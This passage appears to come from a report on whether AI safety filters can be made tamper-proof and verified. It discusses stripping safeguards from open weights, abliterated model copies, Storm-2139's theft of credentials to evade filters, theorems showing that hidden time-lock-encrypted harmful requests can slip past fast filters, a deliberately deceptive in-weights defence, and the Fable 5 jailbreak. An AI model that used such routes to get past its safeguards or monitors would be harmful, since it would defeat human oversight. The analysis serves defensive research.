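| User | Mostly | Can send prompts but can't reach the filter's code or settings |
| Deployer | Partly | Can change any settings that the provider leaves open |
| Thief of a deployer's credentials | Partly | Has the deployer's access until someone notices and cancels it |
| Provider | No | Runs the filter and can alter it or switch it off |
| Weight holder | No | Chooses the software that runs the model |

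The first answer is only "mostly" because users influence the text that the filter reads. Capobianco and colleagues count corrupting the input to an operating system's check as tampering. By that standard, a user who disguises a harmful answer so that the filter misclassifies it has tampered with the check. Under a narrower definition of tampering, the filter is intact and has only misclassified the answer.

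### Running the weights without the layer

A steering layer sits outside the weights, so anyone who runs a model on their own computer can leave the layer out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that malicious users of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, can delete the code meant to prevent harmful uses, fine-tune the model for harmful purposes, or undo its safety training. Deleting the code is enough to remove a steering layer, and fine-tuning can then remove the model's own refusals.

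Bengio and colleagues note that many users won't have the skill or motivation to remove or disable the layer. But one skilled person can share the result with everyone else. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) reports that copies altered to stop refusing requests appear within days of essentially every popular model's release.

Developers can't undo a release either. A hosting site can take a model down, which deters casual users, but other copies survive. When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can update its classifiers for all its users at once, whereas the developer of an open model can only publish a new version and hope that people switch. Licence terms are a weak substitute for control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military projects used Meta's open models although the licence prohibited it.

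Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights Stability AI released in 2022, came with a removable safety checker. This separate program computed an embedding of each finished picture, compared it with stored embeddings for a fixed list of sexual concepts, and replaced the picture with a black one if any match was too close. The generator didn't depend on the checker's output, so anyone running the software could leave the checker out. The checker could help a website operator keep explicit pictures from visitors, but it couldn't stop people running the software themselves from making them.

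Filters can still be useful with open models. A hospital might run an open model so that patient records stay on its own machines, and add a filter that its staff can't change. The filter would be tamper-proof against the staff but not against the hospital.

A company that keeps its weights private avoids these problems only as long as nobody steals the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not be able to stop the best-resourced attackers. Someone who stole the weights could run one of the most capable models without any of the filters built for it.

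### Building safeguards into the weights

Anyone who holds the weights can discard outside code, so some developers try to make the model itself less useful for harm before they release it. One way is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, since a capability the model never learned should be harder to restore than one it has learned to withhold. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that removing harmful examples from training data can be ten times more effective against malicious fine-tuning than defences added after training. They warn that this filtering may also weaken beneficial capabilities. That seems especially likely for hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

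A second approach is unlearning, in which developers adjust a trained model so that it no longer produces certain content. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* that this offers little protection against later fine-tuning. They applied four existing unlearning methods to a small model, then fine-tuned it on new facts about the authors covered by the unlearning. With the method that suppressed the new facts most, the score for how readily the model reproduced them rose from 0.032 before fine-tuning to 0.257 afterwards.

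Li, Wang and colleagues' remedy is to limit what the model can learn from fine-tuning on forbidden topics. Let *z* be the weighted sum of a unit's inputs and *φ*(*z*) its output. Fine-tuning changes each weight in proportion to a gradient, and for the weights feeding into this unit, the gradient contains the factor *φ′*(*z*), the slope of the output at *z*. A common choice of *φ* returns *z* when it is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope is zero for every negative *z*. They train the model so that forbidden topics push *z* well below zero in selected units, which then pass on little or no learning signal from text about those topics.

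The method resisted fine-tuning better than existing unlearning methods did in several model families. But the theory covers only a single small update, and the definition of success applies to a specified class of attacks, while someone who has the weights can use attacks outside that class.

Russinovich of Microsoft instead assumes that attackers will remove a model's refusals. He trains the model so that, if they do, it gives fluent but wrong answers to dangerous questions. He argues that existing deceptive defences outside the weights "can be discarded by an attacker", so this one has to be in the weights.

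Russinovich tested this training with a harmless marker phrase. He taught a model to produce the phrase while the software simulated the removal of its refusals. The trained model produced it in 0.55% of answers normally and in 99.98% after a real attack. When he taught the phrase without the simulation, the figures were 78.31% normally and 0.14% after an attack. Training with the simulation therefore made the model produce the phrase almost only after an attack.

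He then applied the full method to eight models, and seven met the criteria he had set in advance. After an attack, between 51% and 90% of those seven models' answers to dangerous questions contained what an automated judge considered a fatal flaw. This was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in undefended models. Someone who can't tell good answers from bad ones would have little reason to trust the defended models' answers.

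The defence has large gaps, which Russinovich acknowledges. Repeated sampling recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of test prompts on one model, and considerably more on some others. The defence doesn't affect jailbreaks of the unaltered model, and it fails if an undefended version is already public. A wrong answer about a dangerous procedure may also be unsafe, and Russinovich writes that safe deployment would need stronger supervision of the false content.

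Some evidence suggests that such measures can work. OpenAI used a few of them for its gpt-oss open models and, according to Bengio and colleagues, reported that maliciously fine-tuned versions did not reach its thresholds for high capability. But these measures can't be tamper-proof in Anderson's sense, because whoever holds the model can change every number in it. They can only make the changes harder to carry out or the resulting model less useful.

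### What deployers can change

A deployer that rents access to a model can't change the weights, but it can often adjust the filters. The table compares some of the filter settings at three large cloud providers.

| Filter | Default | Who can turn it off |
|---|---|---|
| Azure: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm | Blocks medium and high severity | Customers with Microsoft's approval |
| Azure: jailbreak detection | On | Any customer |
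| Google: hate speech, harassment, sexual and dangerous content | Off | Any customer |
| Google: child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information | On | No customer |
| AWS: organisation-wide guardrail | Set by the organisation | The organisation's management account |

According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, any Azure customer can weaken the main filters without approval by raising the threshold so that they block only high-severity content. Customers need approval to switch a filter off completely or to have it label content without blocking it. Only "managed customers" may apply for approval, and Microsoft says that it isn't currently possible to become one.

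Google leaves more to the customer by turning off the filters for all four adjustable categories by default in Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*. If a developer doesn't change the settings, these filters block nothing, although the model may still refuse requests.

Some deployers have good reasons to loosen a filter. For example, a company that helps moderators review violent posts needs a model that can discuss violence. Whether this counts as tampering depends on whose policy the filter enforces. If the filter exists to keep a company's chatbot polite, the company owns the policy and may change it, much as the Air Force could change its own access lists. If it exists to protect the public from weapons, the deployer is one of the parties it has to restrain, so a setting the deployer can change is a weakness.

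AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) describes a policy that an organisation's management account can impose on every account in the organisation. If several guardrails apply, AWS enforces all of them, so a department can add restrictions but can't remove the organisation's. This is close to what Anderson wanted, because the people subject to the check don't control it.

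In Azure, where guardrails for AI agents are still in preview, an agent inherits its model's guardrail unless a developer assigns it another, which completely replaces the original. In Microsoft's example, the model's guardrail checks for violence but the agent's own guardrail doesn't check tool calls for it, so Azure doesn't scan those calls for violence. A developer customising an agent could therefore remove a protection by accident.

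### Stolen credentials and Storm-2139

An API key identifies an account, but not the person using it. Someone who steals a key gets the customer's access and may get any exemption the provider has granted that customer. Anderson's design assumed that the system could reliably identify its users, and a stolen key defeats this assumption before any filter runs.

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people over such a case in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. It calls the group Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members collected customer credentials exposed in public sources, used them to enter AI services, altered what the services could do and resold the access. Some members developed the tools, others supplied them to buyers, and the buyers produced images, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

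Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) names four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and alleges that they used Azure OpenAI to generate thousands of harmful images. These are one party's allegations, but they describe two separate failures. People used stolen credentials to get into the service, then took further measures to get around its safeguards. Three of the alleged users gained unlawful access but apparently made nothing that broke Microsoft's content rules, so in their cases only the identification of users had failed.

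The court let Microsoft seize a website important to the operation. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* says the seizures cut off the group's revenue. The complaint relies on several laws, including the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which is best known for banning the circumvention of copy protection. If courts apply that ban to AI safeguards, people who evade a filter could face penalties. But a lawsuit begins only after someone notices the abuse, and it works best against people and websites within a court's reach.

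### Remote attestation

The provider can disable its own filter, and its customers would normally have no way to tell. Earlier reporting that Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off shows that this concern is not just theoretical. Remote attestation is a way for a customer to check what software a distant machine is running. It relies on processors that can run a program in protected memory, which even the machine's owner can't normally read or change. A check might go like this:

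1. The chip maker gives each processor a secret signing key and issues a certificate that lets others verify its signatures.
2. When the provider starts the service, the processor computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program does. The program should include the filter, its weights and its threshold, as well as the code that withholds blocked answers.
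3. The customer sends a fresh random number, so that the provider can't reuse an old report.
4. The processor signs a report containing the hash, the random number and a public encryption key that belongs to the running program.
5. The customer verifies the signature and compares the hash with the expected one.
6. The customer encrypts requests with the program's public key, so that only the program it has checked can read them.

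If everything matches, the customer knows that the processor loaded the expected program, but not how well the classifier judges text. A filter that misses half of all harmful answers would still pass attestation if its code and weights were the expected ones.

The hash is also useful only if someone trustworthy has examined the program it was computed from. Suppose the program reads its blocking threshold from a separate file that the hash doesn't cover. The provider could set the threshold so high that the filter never blocks anything, and the attestation would still succeed. This is why definitions of tamper-proofness cover a monitor's data as well as its code.

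Attestation makes the chip maker part of the trusted computing base. Researchers with physical access to the machine have repeatedly broken protections of this kind, and a provider usually has that access. So attestation is better evidence against careless changes, or tampering by a dishonest employee without access to the hardware, than against tampering by a determined provider.

The extra computation comes mainly from encrypting data as it moves in and out of protected memory, and is usually small compared with the work of running a large model. Reviewing updates may be a bigger burden, because every change to the filter produces a new hash that someone has to approve before customers can rely on it. A provider that needs to fix a jailbreak within hours may not want to wait for an outside reviewer.

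### Cryptographic proof of inference

A cryptographic proof can remove the need to trust a particular chip. The provider sends evidence that it performed a specified computation, and the customer checks it with much less work than repeating the computation. Zero-knowledge proofs can also keep the model's weights secret. But *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that these proofs take minutes per query for large language models, which is too slow for a chatbot. A method called TOPLOC is faster, but the customer needs the weights and a powerful graphics processor, and must repeat much of the computation.

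Baser and colleagues propose a cheaper method based on commitments. A commitment is a short tag computed from a large set of numbers, and nobody can feasibly change one of the numbers later and still make it match the tag. The method works roughly as follows:

1. A trusted party generates public parameters once and keeps the secret behind them hidden. Anyone who learned this secret could forge proofs.
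2. The provider runs the model and records the activations in its layers.
3. It encodes the activations as polynomials, computes a commitment to them and sends this along with the answer.
4. The customer chooses some points to inspect, concentrating on the layers that affect the output most.
5. The provider reveals the values at those points, with a short proof that each one matches the commitment.
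6. The customer checks the proofs without running the model.

For LLaMA2, an older open model, this added 0.97% to the provider's running time, and the customer's checks took 0.12% as long as running the model. The overhead is low because the customer inspects only a sample. In a simplified version where the customer picks *k* points at random and a share *f* of all points would reveal a false computation, the chance of missing the deception is (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With 100 inspections, this is about 0.6% if 5% of the points would reveal it, but about 90% if only 0.1% would. Choosing the most important layers is meant to improve these odds. The cryptography makes it practically impossible to lie about a committed value, but the customer may still miss the values that would reveal the deception.

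To apply this to an output filter, the provider would have to prove that the main model ran, that the classifier ran on the same text the provider delivered, and that the software enforced the classifier's result. The protocol also has the trusted party publish the model, which suits open weights better than a company's private classifier. As with attestation, a valid proof would show that the classifier produced the score, but the score could still be wrong.

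### Who must demand the proof

Neither method helps unless someone asks for the proof and refuses to continue without it. A user who wants forbidden text has no reason to ask. Most other users probably wouldn't ask either, because a weapons filter mainly protects people outside the conversation. The demand would have to come from a business customer with its own legal duties, an auditor, a regulator, or a developer that licenses its model to other companies.

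The developer can get especially strong protection by encrypting the weights and releasing the decryption key only to a processor that attests it is running the approved program, filter included. A company hosting the model could then serve customers without having a readable copy of the weights, so it couldn't simply run them without the filter. This depends on the same hardware protections and can't help with weights that are already public.

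An auditor or regulator faces a harder problem, because a proof covers only the run it describes. A provider could supply a valid proof for every answer on its public service while running an unfiltered copy of the model on other machines. To rule this out, they would need to know about every machine that holds a usable copy of the weights.

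## Whether the layer is small enough to verify

Attestation can confirm which filter a provider ran, but not whether the filter works. Anderson's third requirement was that someone could prove a monitor correct. This takes an exact specification of what the monitor should do, a monitor small enough to analyse, and a proof that it meets the specification. Proofs about ordinary software have recently become much easier to produce, so size matters less than it used to. But nobody has an exact specification of harmful text, and the classifiers that recognise it best are far larger than the networks that current verification tools can handle.

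### From the Orange Book to seL4

The US Department of Defense turned Anderson's requirements into a rating scale in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1983), known as the Orange Book. B3, the second-highest class, required a system's trusted computing base to mediate every access, resist tampering and be small enough to analyse and test. The highest class, A1, required the same features with stronger evidence. Developers had to write a formal model of the security policy and a formal specification of the top-level design, then show that the design matched the model. They could still show informally that the code matched the design, because the Department considered proofs about source code beyond the technology of the time.

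In 2009, a research team in Australia proved that the C code of seL4, a microkernel (a minimal operating system core), does only what its specification allows. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the kernel has 8,700 lines of C, the proof has 200,000 lines and the work took 20 person-years. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some hand-written assembly code were correct.

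That is about 435 lines of verified code per person-year. At that rate, a million-line system would take about 2,300 person-years, so verification was worth the effort only for very small and very important programs.

### Proofs written by Claude

How much code can feasibly be verified has changed quickly. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. Since the proofs are about compiled code, nobody has to trust the compiler.

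The proofs cover 239 entry points, which are test programs that feed data into the libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs address whether each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on inputs under 64 MB. The guarantee holds within a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says the proofs total about 180 million lines, with roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions.

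Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a proof checker will reject any invalid proof and make the model try again. The checker is a small program that people can verify separately. This is close to Anderson's design, since a small, trusted program checks the work of a powerful, untrusted one. It works for proofs because "each step follows from the rules" is an exact condition that a simple program can test.

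Claude also started with a clear target, because people had already settled what correct behaviour was. The project converted existing fuzz tests, which feed a program unusual data to see whether it breaks, into formal specifications. Almost any program can reasonably be required never to crash. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, follows the format's published standard.

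Verification specialists now see specification and modelling as the hard part. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that these have become the bottleneck as proofs get easier to produce. Their employer sells verification services, but independent writers make similar points. Wayne (2026) writes in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, "To verify a property, we need to have a property to verify". In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the technology but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

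Much of an output filter could benefit from cheap proofs all the same. The routing code, which moves text between the model, the classifier and the user, has requirements that an engineer can state exactly:

- The software sends a piece of text only after the classifier has scored that same piece of text.
- It withholds the text if the score reaches the threshold.
- It also withholds the text if the classifier crashes or takes too long.
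- Only authorised accounts can change the threshold.

The first rule prevents the kind of mismatch found in AppArmor, where the check evaluated one thing and the system opened another. The third would stop text from going out unfiltered during an outage, which Azure's default allows. A proof of all four would be valuable, and Claude's results suggest that it is now practical, at least for code that engineers can separate from the rest of the service.

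But the proof would treat the classifier's score as a given. Making proofs easier to write doesn't help much with the classifier itself. A programmer can write basic inference for a language model in about a thousand lines, and Claude could presumably prove that those lines multiply the right numbers together. But that proof wouldn't show whether the model's billions of learned numbers separate harmful text from harmless text, which is what matters, and "harmful" has no formal definition to prove this against.

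### What neural-network verifiers can prove

Researchers have built tools to prove properties of a network with its learned weights. Given a network *f*, a set of inputs *X* and a set of permitted outputs *Y*, these tools search for a proof that *f*(*x*) is in *Y* for every *x* in *X*. The most common property is local robustness, which means that the network gives the same label to every input within a small distance of one example. If the example is a photograph, *X* might contain every version in which each pixel changes by at most a small amount.

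Most leading tools pass bounds through the network. Suppose one unit computes 2*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> and replaces negative results with zero. If *x*<sub>1</sub> can range from 0.9 to 1.1 and *x*<sub>2</sub> from 0.4 to 0.6, the result must lie between 1.2 and 1.8. The tool calculates such a range for each unit, layer by layer. If the final ranges exclude every wrong label, it has proved the property for infinitely many inputs.

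The ranges are safe but usually too wide, because they ignore how the units depend on one another. When they are too wide to settle the question, the tool splits the problem into cases, such as one where a unit's result is positive and one where it is negative. Each split can double the number of cases, so 30 undecided units could produce more than a billion cases.

An annual competition shows how large a network these methods can handle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that thirteen tools took part, and that the networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The table compares some of these networks with published guard models.

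| Network | Role | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Text filter in the competition | About 4,200 |
| Small vision transformers | Image classifiers in the competition | 68,000 to 76,000 |
| Prompt Guard | Guard model | 86 million |
| VGGNet16 | Largest network in the competition | 138 million |
| WildGuard | Guard model | 7 billion |
| Llama Guard 3 | Guard model | 8 billion |

Llama Guard 3 is nearly 60 times the size of VGGNet16, and even this understates the gap, because a network can be included in the competition even if the tools can't prove every property proposed for it. The competition included only 18 properties for VGGNet16, with an average time limit of 20 minutes each, and some of them allowed only a single pixel to change.

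Prompt Guard is smaller than VGGNet16, so its parameter count alone doesn't rule out verification. But it is a transformer, the type of network that language models use, and transformers are harder to bound. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes how the team that proposed the vision transformers cut the number of layers to two or three and replaced one standard component with another. The resulting networks classified only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. Prompt Guard has more than 1,000 times as many parameters as either of them.

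The tools are improving, partly with the help of AI. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code to build vibecheck, which took second place in the 2026 competition after two months of development. But verifiers are large programs and may have bugs. The organisers can test a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no equally simple test for a claim that no counterexample exists. Some of the benchmarks therefore include problems with known answers, to catch tools that "prove" false statements. Many of the proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their numbers, so a proof may not hold for the network as it actually runs.

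### A verified text filter

The safeNLP benchmark comes closest to an output filter, and its proposers suggest that verified networks of this kind could screen text for larger systems. One of its two networks is meant to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The other deals with medical questions. The proposers prepared the problems as follows:

1. They took a sentence of the kind that the network should recognise and generated variations with the same meaning, by changing characters or words or by having a language model rephrase the whole sentence.
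2. A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, turned each variation into an embedding, which the benchmark represents as 30 numbers.
3. They drew the smallest box in this 30-dimensional space that contained all the variations.
4. The verifier has 20 seconds to prove that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly.

The proof covers infinitely many points, but its connection to language is weaker than it appears. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The box may also contain points that correspond to no sentence, or to a sentence with a different meaning. The verification also excludes Sentence-BERT, the network that maps each sentence to a point. The verified part has about 4,200 parameters because Sentence-BERT, which is much larger and has no proof, has already done most of the interpretation of the text.

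### A probe with 491,520 weights

Anthropic's linear probe has the same structure on a larger scale. Suppose a model has 60 layers with 8,192 activations each. A probe that reads every activation needs 60 × 8,192 = 491,520 weights and one constant, which would fit in about a megabyte.

If every activation can change by at most *δ*, the probe's score can change by at most *δ* times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This bound is exact and does not require splitting into cases, so the mechanism is easy to analyse. If the weights have an average size of 0.001, the sum is about 492, so changing every activation by 0.01 could lower the score by as much as 4.9, enough to reduce an estimated 95% probability of harm to 12%.

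There may be no text that could cause that particular change, because users type a prompt and the model computes the activations from it. To find out which combinations of activations are possible, or to prove that a description of a weapon always produces a high score, an analyst would have to reason about the whole model. A standard transformer with these dimensions has roughly 12 × 8,192<sup>2</sup> weights in each layer, or about 48 billion in total, nearly 100,000 times as many as the probe.

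The model therefore joins the trusted computing base. This is awkward because the model is also the subject the probe checks. An operating system's monitor doesn't normally rely on the program it checks for an accurate description of the request. Any retraining could also change what the activations represent, so evidence about the probe might not carry over to a new version of the model.

The probe may still be a good filter, but the evidence that it works comes from tests, and its small size does not make it easier to prove that it recognises harm.

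### Certified defences

Some defences come with a certificate, a proof that a limited class of changes can't defeat them. The clearest measurements come from image classifiers. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no permitted change to the pixels would alter the label. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks trained to be easy to certify, using images whose pixel values run from 0 to 255.

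| Image set | Permitted change to each pixel | Correct | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

The permitted changes are barely visible, if at all. Ordinary networks label well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so a network certified against changes of 8 loses much of its accuracy. Verification also remains slow. Across six such networks, about 5% of 60,000 attempts hit the 1,000-second time limit.

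Text can't be changed by tiny amounts the way a pixel's brightness can, so certificates for language models usually cover attacks that add up to a fixed number of tokens. A method called erase-and-check runs a safety filter on the prompt and on shortened copies of it. If the attacker may add up to 20 tokens to the end of a forbidden request, the software checks the full prompt, then the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. One of these 21 versions must be the original request. If the filter flags that request, the software blocks the longer prompt too, whatever the extra tokens are.

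The proof is short and needs no analysis of the filter's weights, so it works for a filter of any size. But checking takes much more computation if the attacker can put the tokens anywhere. For a 100-token prompt with up to three added tokens, the software would need to run 166,751 checks. More checks also mean more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless texts, 21 checks could raise that rate to about 2%.

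The certificate guarantees that the filter will treat a padded request at least as strictly as the plain one. It doesn't guarantee that the filter recognises the plain request, and it doesn't cover someone who rewords the request or splits it into several questions. Certificates for images have the same limit, since a network can be provably robust on a picture of a lorry that it confidently classifies as a ship.

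### Two theorems about filters

A future tool might be able to verify a small filter, but a small filter may not be able to do the job. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that in some cases it can't. Its first theorem concerns filters that read prompts and run much faster than the model they protect. For any source of varied, innocent prompts, there is a model and a second source whose prompts make that model produce harmful output, yet no such filter can distinguish them from the innocent ones.

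The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that take a set amount of time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. The standard example starts with a number *n* = *pq*, where *p* and *q* are secret primes, and a starting number *r*. The task is to square *r* repeatedly, *t* times, keeping only the remainder after division by *n* at each step. The solution is

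*s* = *r*<sup>2<sup>*t*</sup></sup> mod *n*.

Anyone who knows *p* and *q* can shorten the calculation by replacing the exponent with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). With *p* = 3, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, the exponent is 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024. Dividing this by 2 × 10 = 20 leaves a remainder of 4, so the solution is 2<sup>4</sup> = 16. Without the primes, a solver has to do all ten squarings. For primes hundreds of digits long and a large *t*, cryptographers believe that no method is much faster than doing the squarings one after another, but nobody has proved it.

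In outline, the argument has four steps:

1. A text generator makes random choices, so a string of random bits lies behind every text it writes. Ball and colleagues design a way of generating text that lets someone with the same generator recover those bits from the text.
2. The second source replaces the random bits with a time-lock puzzle and a harmful request encrypted with the puzzle's solution. Until someone solves the puzzle, these bits look random, so the resulting prompt looks like any other innocent prompt.
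3. The model, which has been specially constructed for the proof, recovers the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.
4. A fast filter that could pick out these prompts would have found a way to defeat the puzzle, which contradicts the assumption.

The paper's fourth theorem applies the idea to output filters. For every model, there is a definition of harm and a second model, with a similar running time, whose outputs are harmful by that definition. No efficient filter can tell these outputs from the first model's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The filter may read the prompt as well as the answer, so the result covers exchange classifiers, which the earlier impossibility proof by Glukhov and colleagues did not.

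Ball and colleagues conclude that developers can't make a model safe with filters that have no access to its internals. They add that a developer who made the filter as capable as the model would need a way to make sure the filter itself was safe, and might as well use the filter in place of the model.

### What the theorems leave open

Both results show that certain models exist, but ordinary training wouldn't produce them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may behave in a contrived way, but argue that flaws that first looked artificial have later caused real damage. They cite the 2016 attack on Ethereum, a platform for automated contracts, in which thieves exploited a supposedly theoretical weakness to take more than $60 million. The analogy is somewhat persuasive for a deployer that uses a model from a supplier it doesn't trust, since nobody can currently inspect a large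 model's weights and rule out hidden behaviour. It is less persuasive for a company that trained the model itself and mainly worries about its users.

In the formal version of the first theorem, "much faster" means that the filter's running time grows more slowly than *t*<sup>*ε*</sup>, for some unspecified *ε* between 0 and 1. If *ε* were one half and the model spent a trillion steps on the puzzle, the theorem would cover filters limited to about a million steps. A classifier that uses a tenth as much computation as the model would far exceed that limit, so the theorem doesn't show that it must fail.

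The first theorem concerns only prompts. Its model might answer the hidden request in plain English, which an output filter could catch. The theorem for outputs avoids this by defining harm in terms of a puzzle hidden in the text. In the main version, the puzzle takes so long to solve that no human reader could solve it either. This definition fits weapon instructions poorly, because they are useful to a novice only if the novice can understand them. It better fits advice whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as Ball and colleagues' example of a business plan that saves money by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain kinds of client.

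A filter could also reword each prompt before passing it on, which would probably scramble a message hidden in the exact choice of words. Ball and colleagues also have a theorem about rewording, but it applies only when some watermark (a statistical mark hidden in a text) could survive the rewording. They say fully provable watermarks of this kind are beyond the state of the art.

Most importantly, worst-case performance is a poor guide to average performance. Many problems that are hard in the worst case have mostly easy instances, and a filter could fail on every prompt from the constructed source while catching nearly all real attacks. Only tests can show how often a filter catches them. The theorems do rule out a general proof that a fast external filter will work for every possible model, so any guarantee would have to rely on facts about the particular model.

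The linear probe reads the model's internal activations, which the filters in the first theorem can't do. If a model decrypted a hidden request, its activations might contain some trace of that request. A probe can therefore be fast and still use information the filters lack, but only by depending on the model's own computation.

### The price of judgement

Published guard models show the conflict between size and ability. Prompt Guard is the only one in the table small enough for the competition's range. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it let through nearly four times as many attacks as the version of WildGuard that also read the answer. WildGuard is about 80 times larger, but the two also differ in training and design, so size can't explain the whole difference. Still, a filter has to understand a text to judge it, even when the text is technical or in another language, and so far only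 large networks do this well.

Better verifiers would only partly ease the conflict. If a tool could handle 8 billion parameters, its users could prove that a guard model's verdict on a given prompt stays the same under a specified set of small changes. They would still have to choose the prompts and the changes, and decide which verdicts were right. A language model could draft a formal definition of harmful text, but people would then need to check that the definition matched what they meant, which is much the same problem as checking the classifier.

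A more practical approach is to divide the system as John Rushby proposed for security kernels. A small, verified core would ensure that all text goes through the classifier and that the software acts on the result. The classifier would be a separate component with its own safety argument, based on testing. Of the failures documented so far, a verified core could have prevented the unfiltered responses during Azure's outages and the agent calls that apparently skipped a custom filter. It would not have stopped the universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers, because the software correctly applied scores that were wrong.

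## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's newest models, and the US government soon barred foreign nationals from using the model. The stakes were unusually high because Fable, which was for the general public, runs on the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and was for a small group of vetted organisations that defend computer systems. Only Fable's safeguards keep its users from Mythos's ability to find and exploit software flaws.

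In Anderson's time, the Air Force could avoid this kind of sharing by buying separate machines. Anthropic took a step toward similar separation with a later model, Claude Opus 5. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, it deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks out of that model's training.

### Fallback routing

When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the software tells the user and passes the request to a weaker model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8. Axios's *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that this applied to certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and to attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers.

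A false alarm therefore inconveniences the user less than a refusal would, because Opus 4.8 can still help with most harmless work. For harmful requests, the arrangement relies on Opus 4.8 being unable to do the dangerous part. SecurityWeek reported that at least 95% of early sessions involved no fallback.

Anthropic sorts security requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
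|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't easily find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow |

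The text of a request often doesn't show which category it belongs to. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, and only the permission distinguishes it from a crime. Anthropic expects to block penetration testing on Fable 5 until it has better ways to give access only to legitimate users.

The rule about finding flaws depends on what other companies' models can do. If a competitor releases a better model, a request that Fable 5 should have blocked before may become acceptable, even though the request and the answer are the same. This is a sensible way to manage risk, but a proof of correctness needs a fixed specification, which this rule doesn't provide.

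### From launch to recall

The main events took just over three weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raises the bypass with senior officials |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
| 14 June | Security experts ask the government to reverse the order |
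| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier |

The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company suspended access for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes the order as the first US use of export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

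A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had not heard earlier of a national security threat. But a White House official, quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

### The administration's case

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, set out the government's position the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a trusted partner had broken the guardrails separating the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. Officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Sacks said Amodei refused. Sacks also pointed out that Anthropic had lobbied for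 the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, and if it is one, any bypass that lets the public use it is serious.

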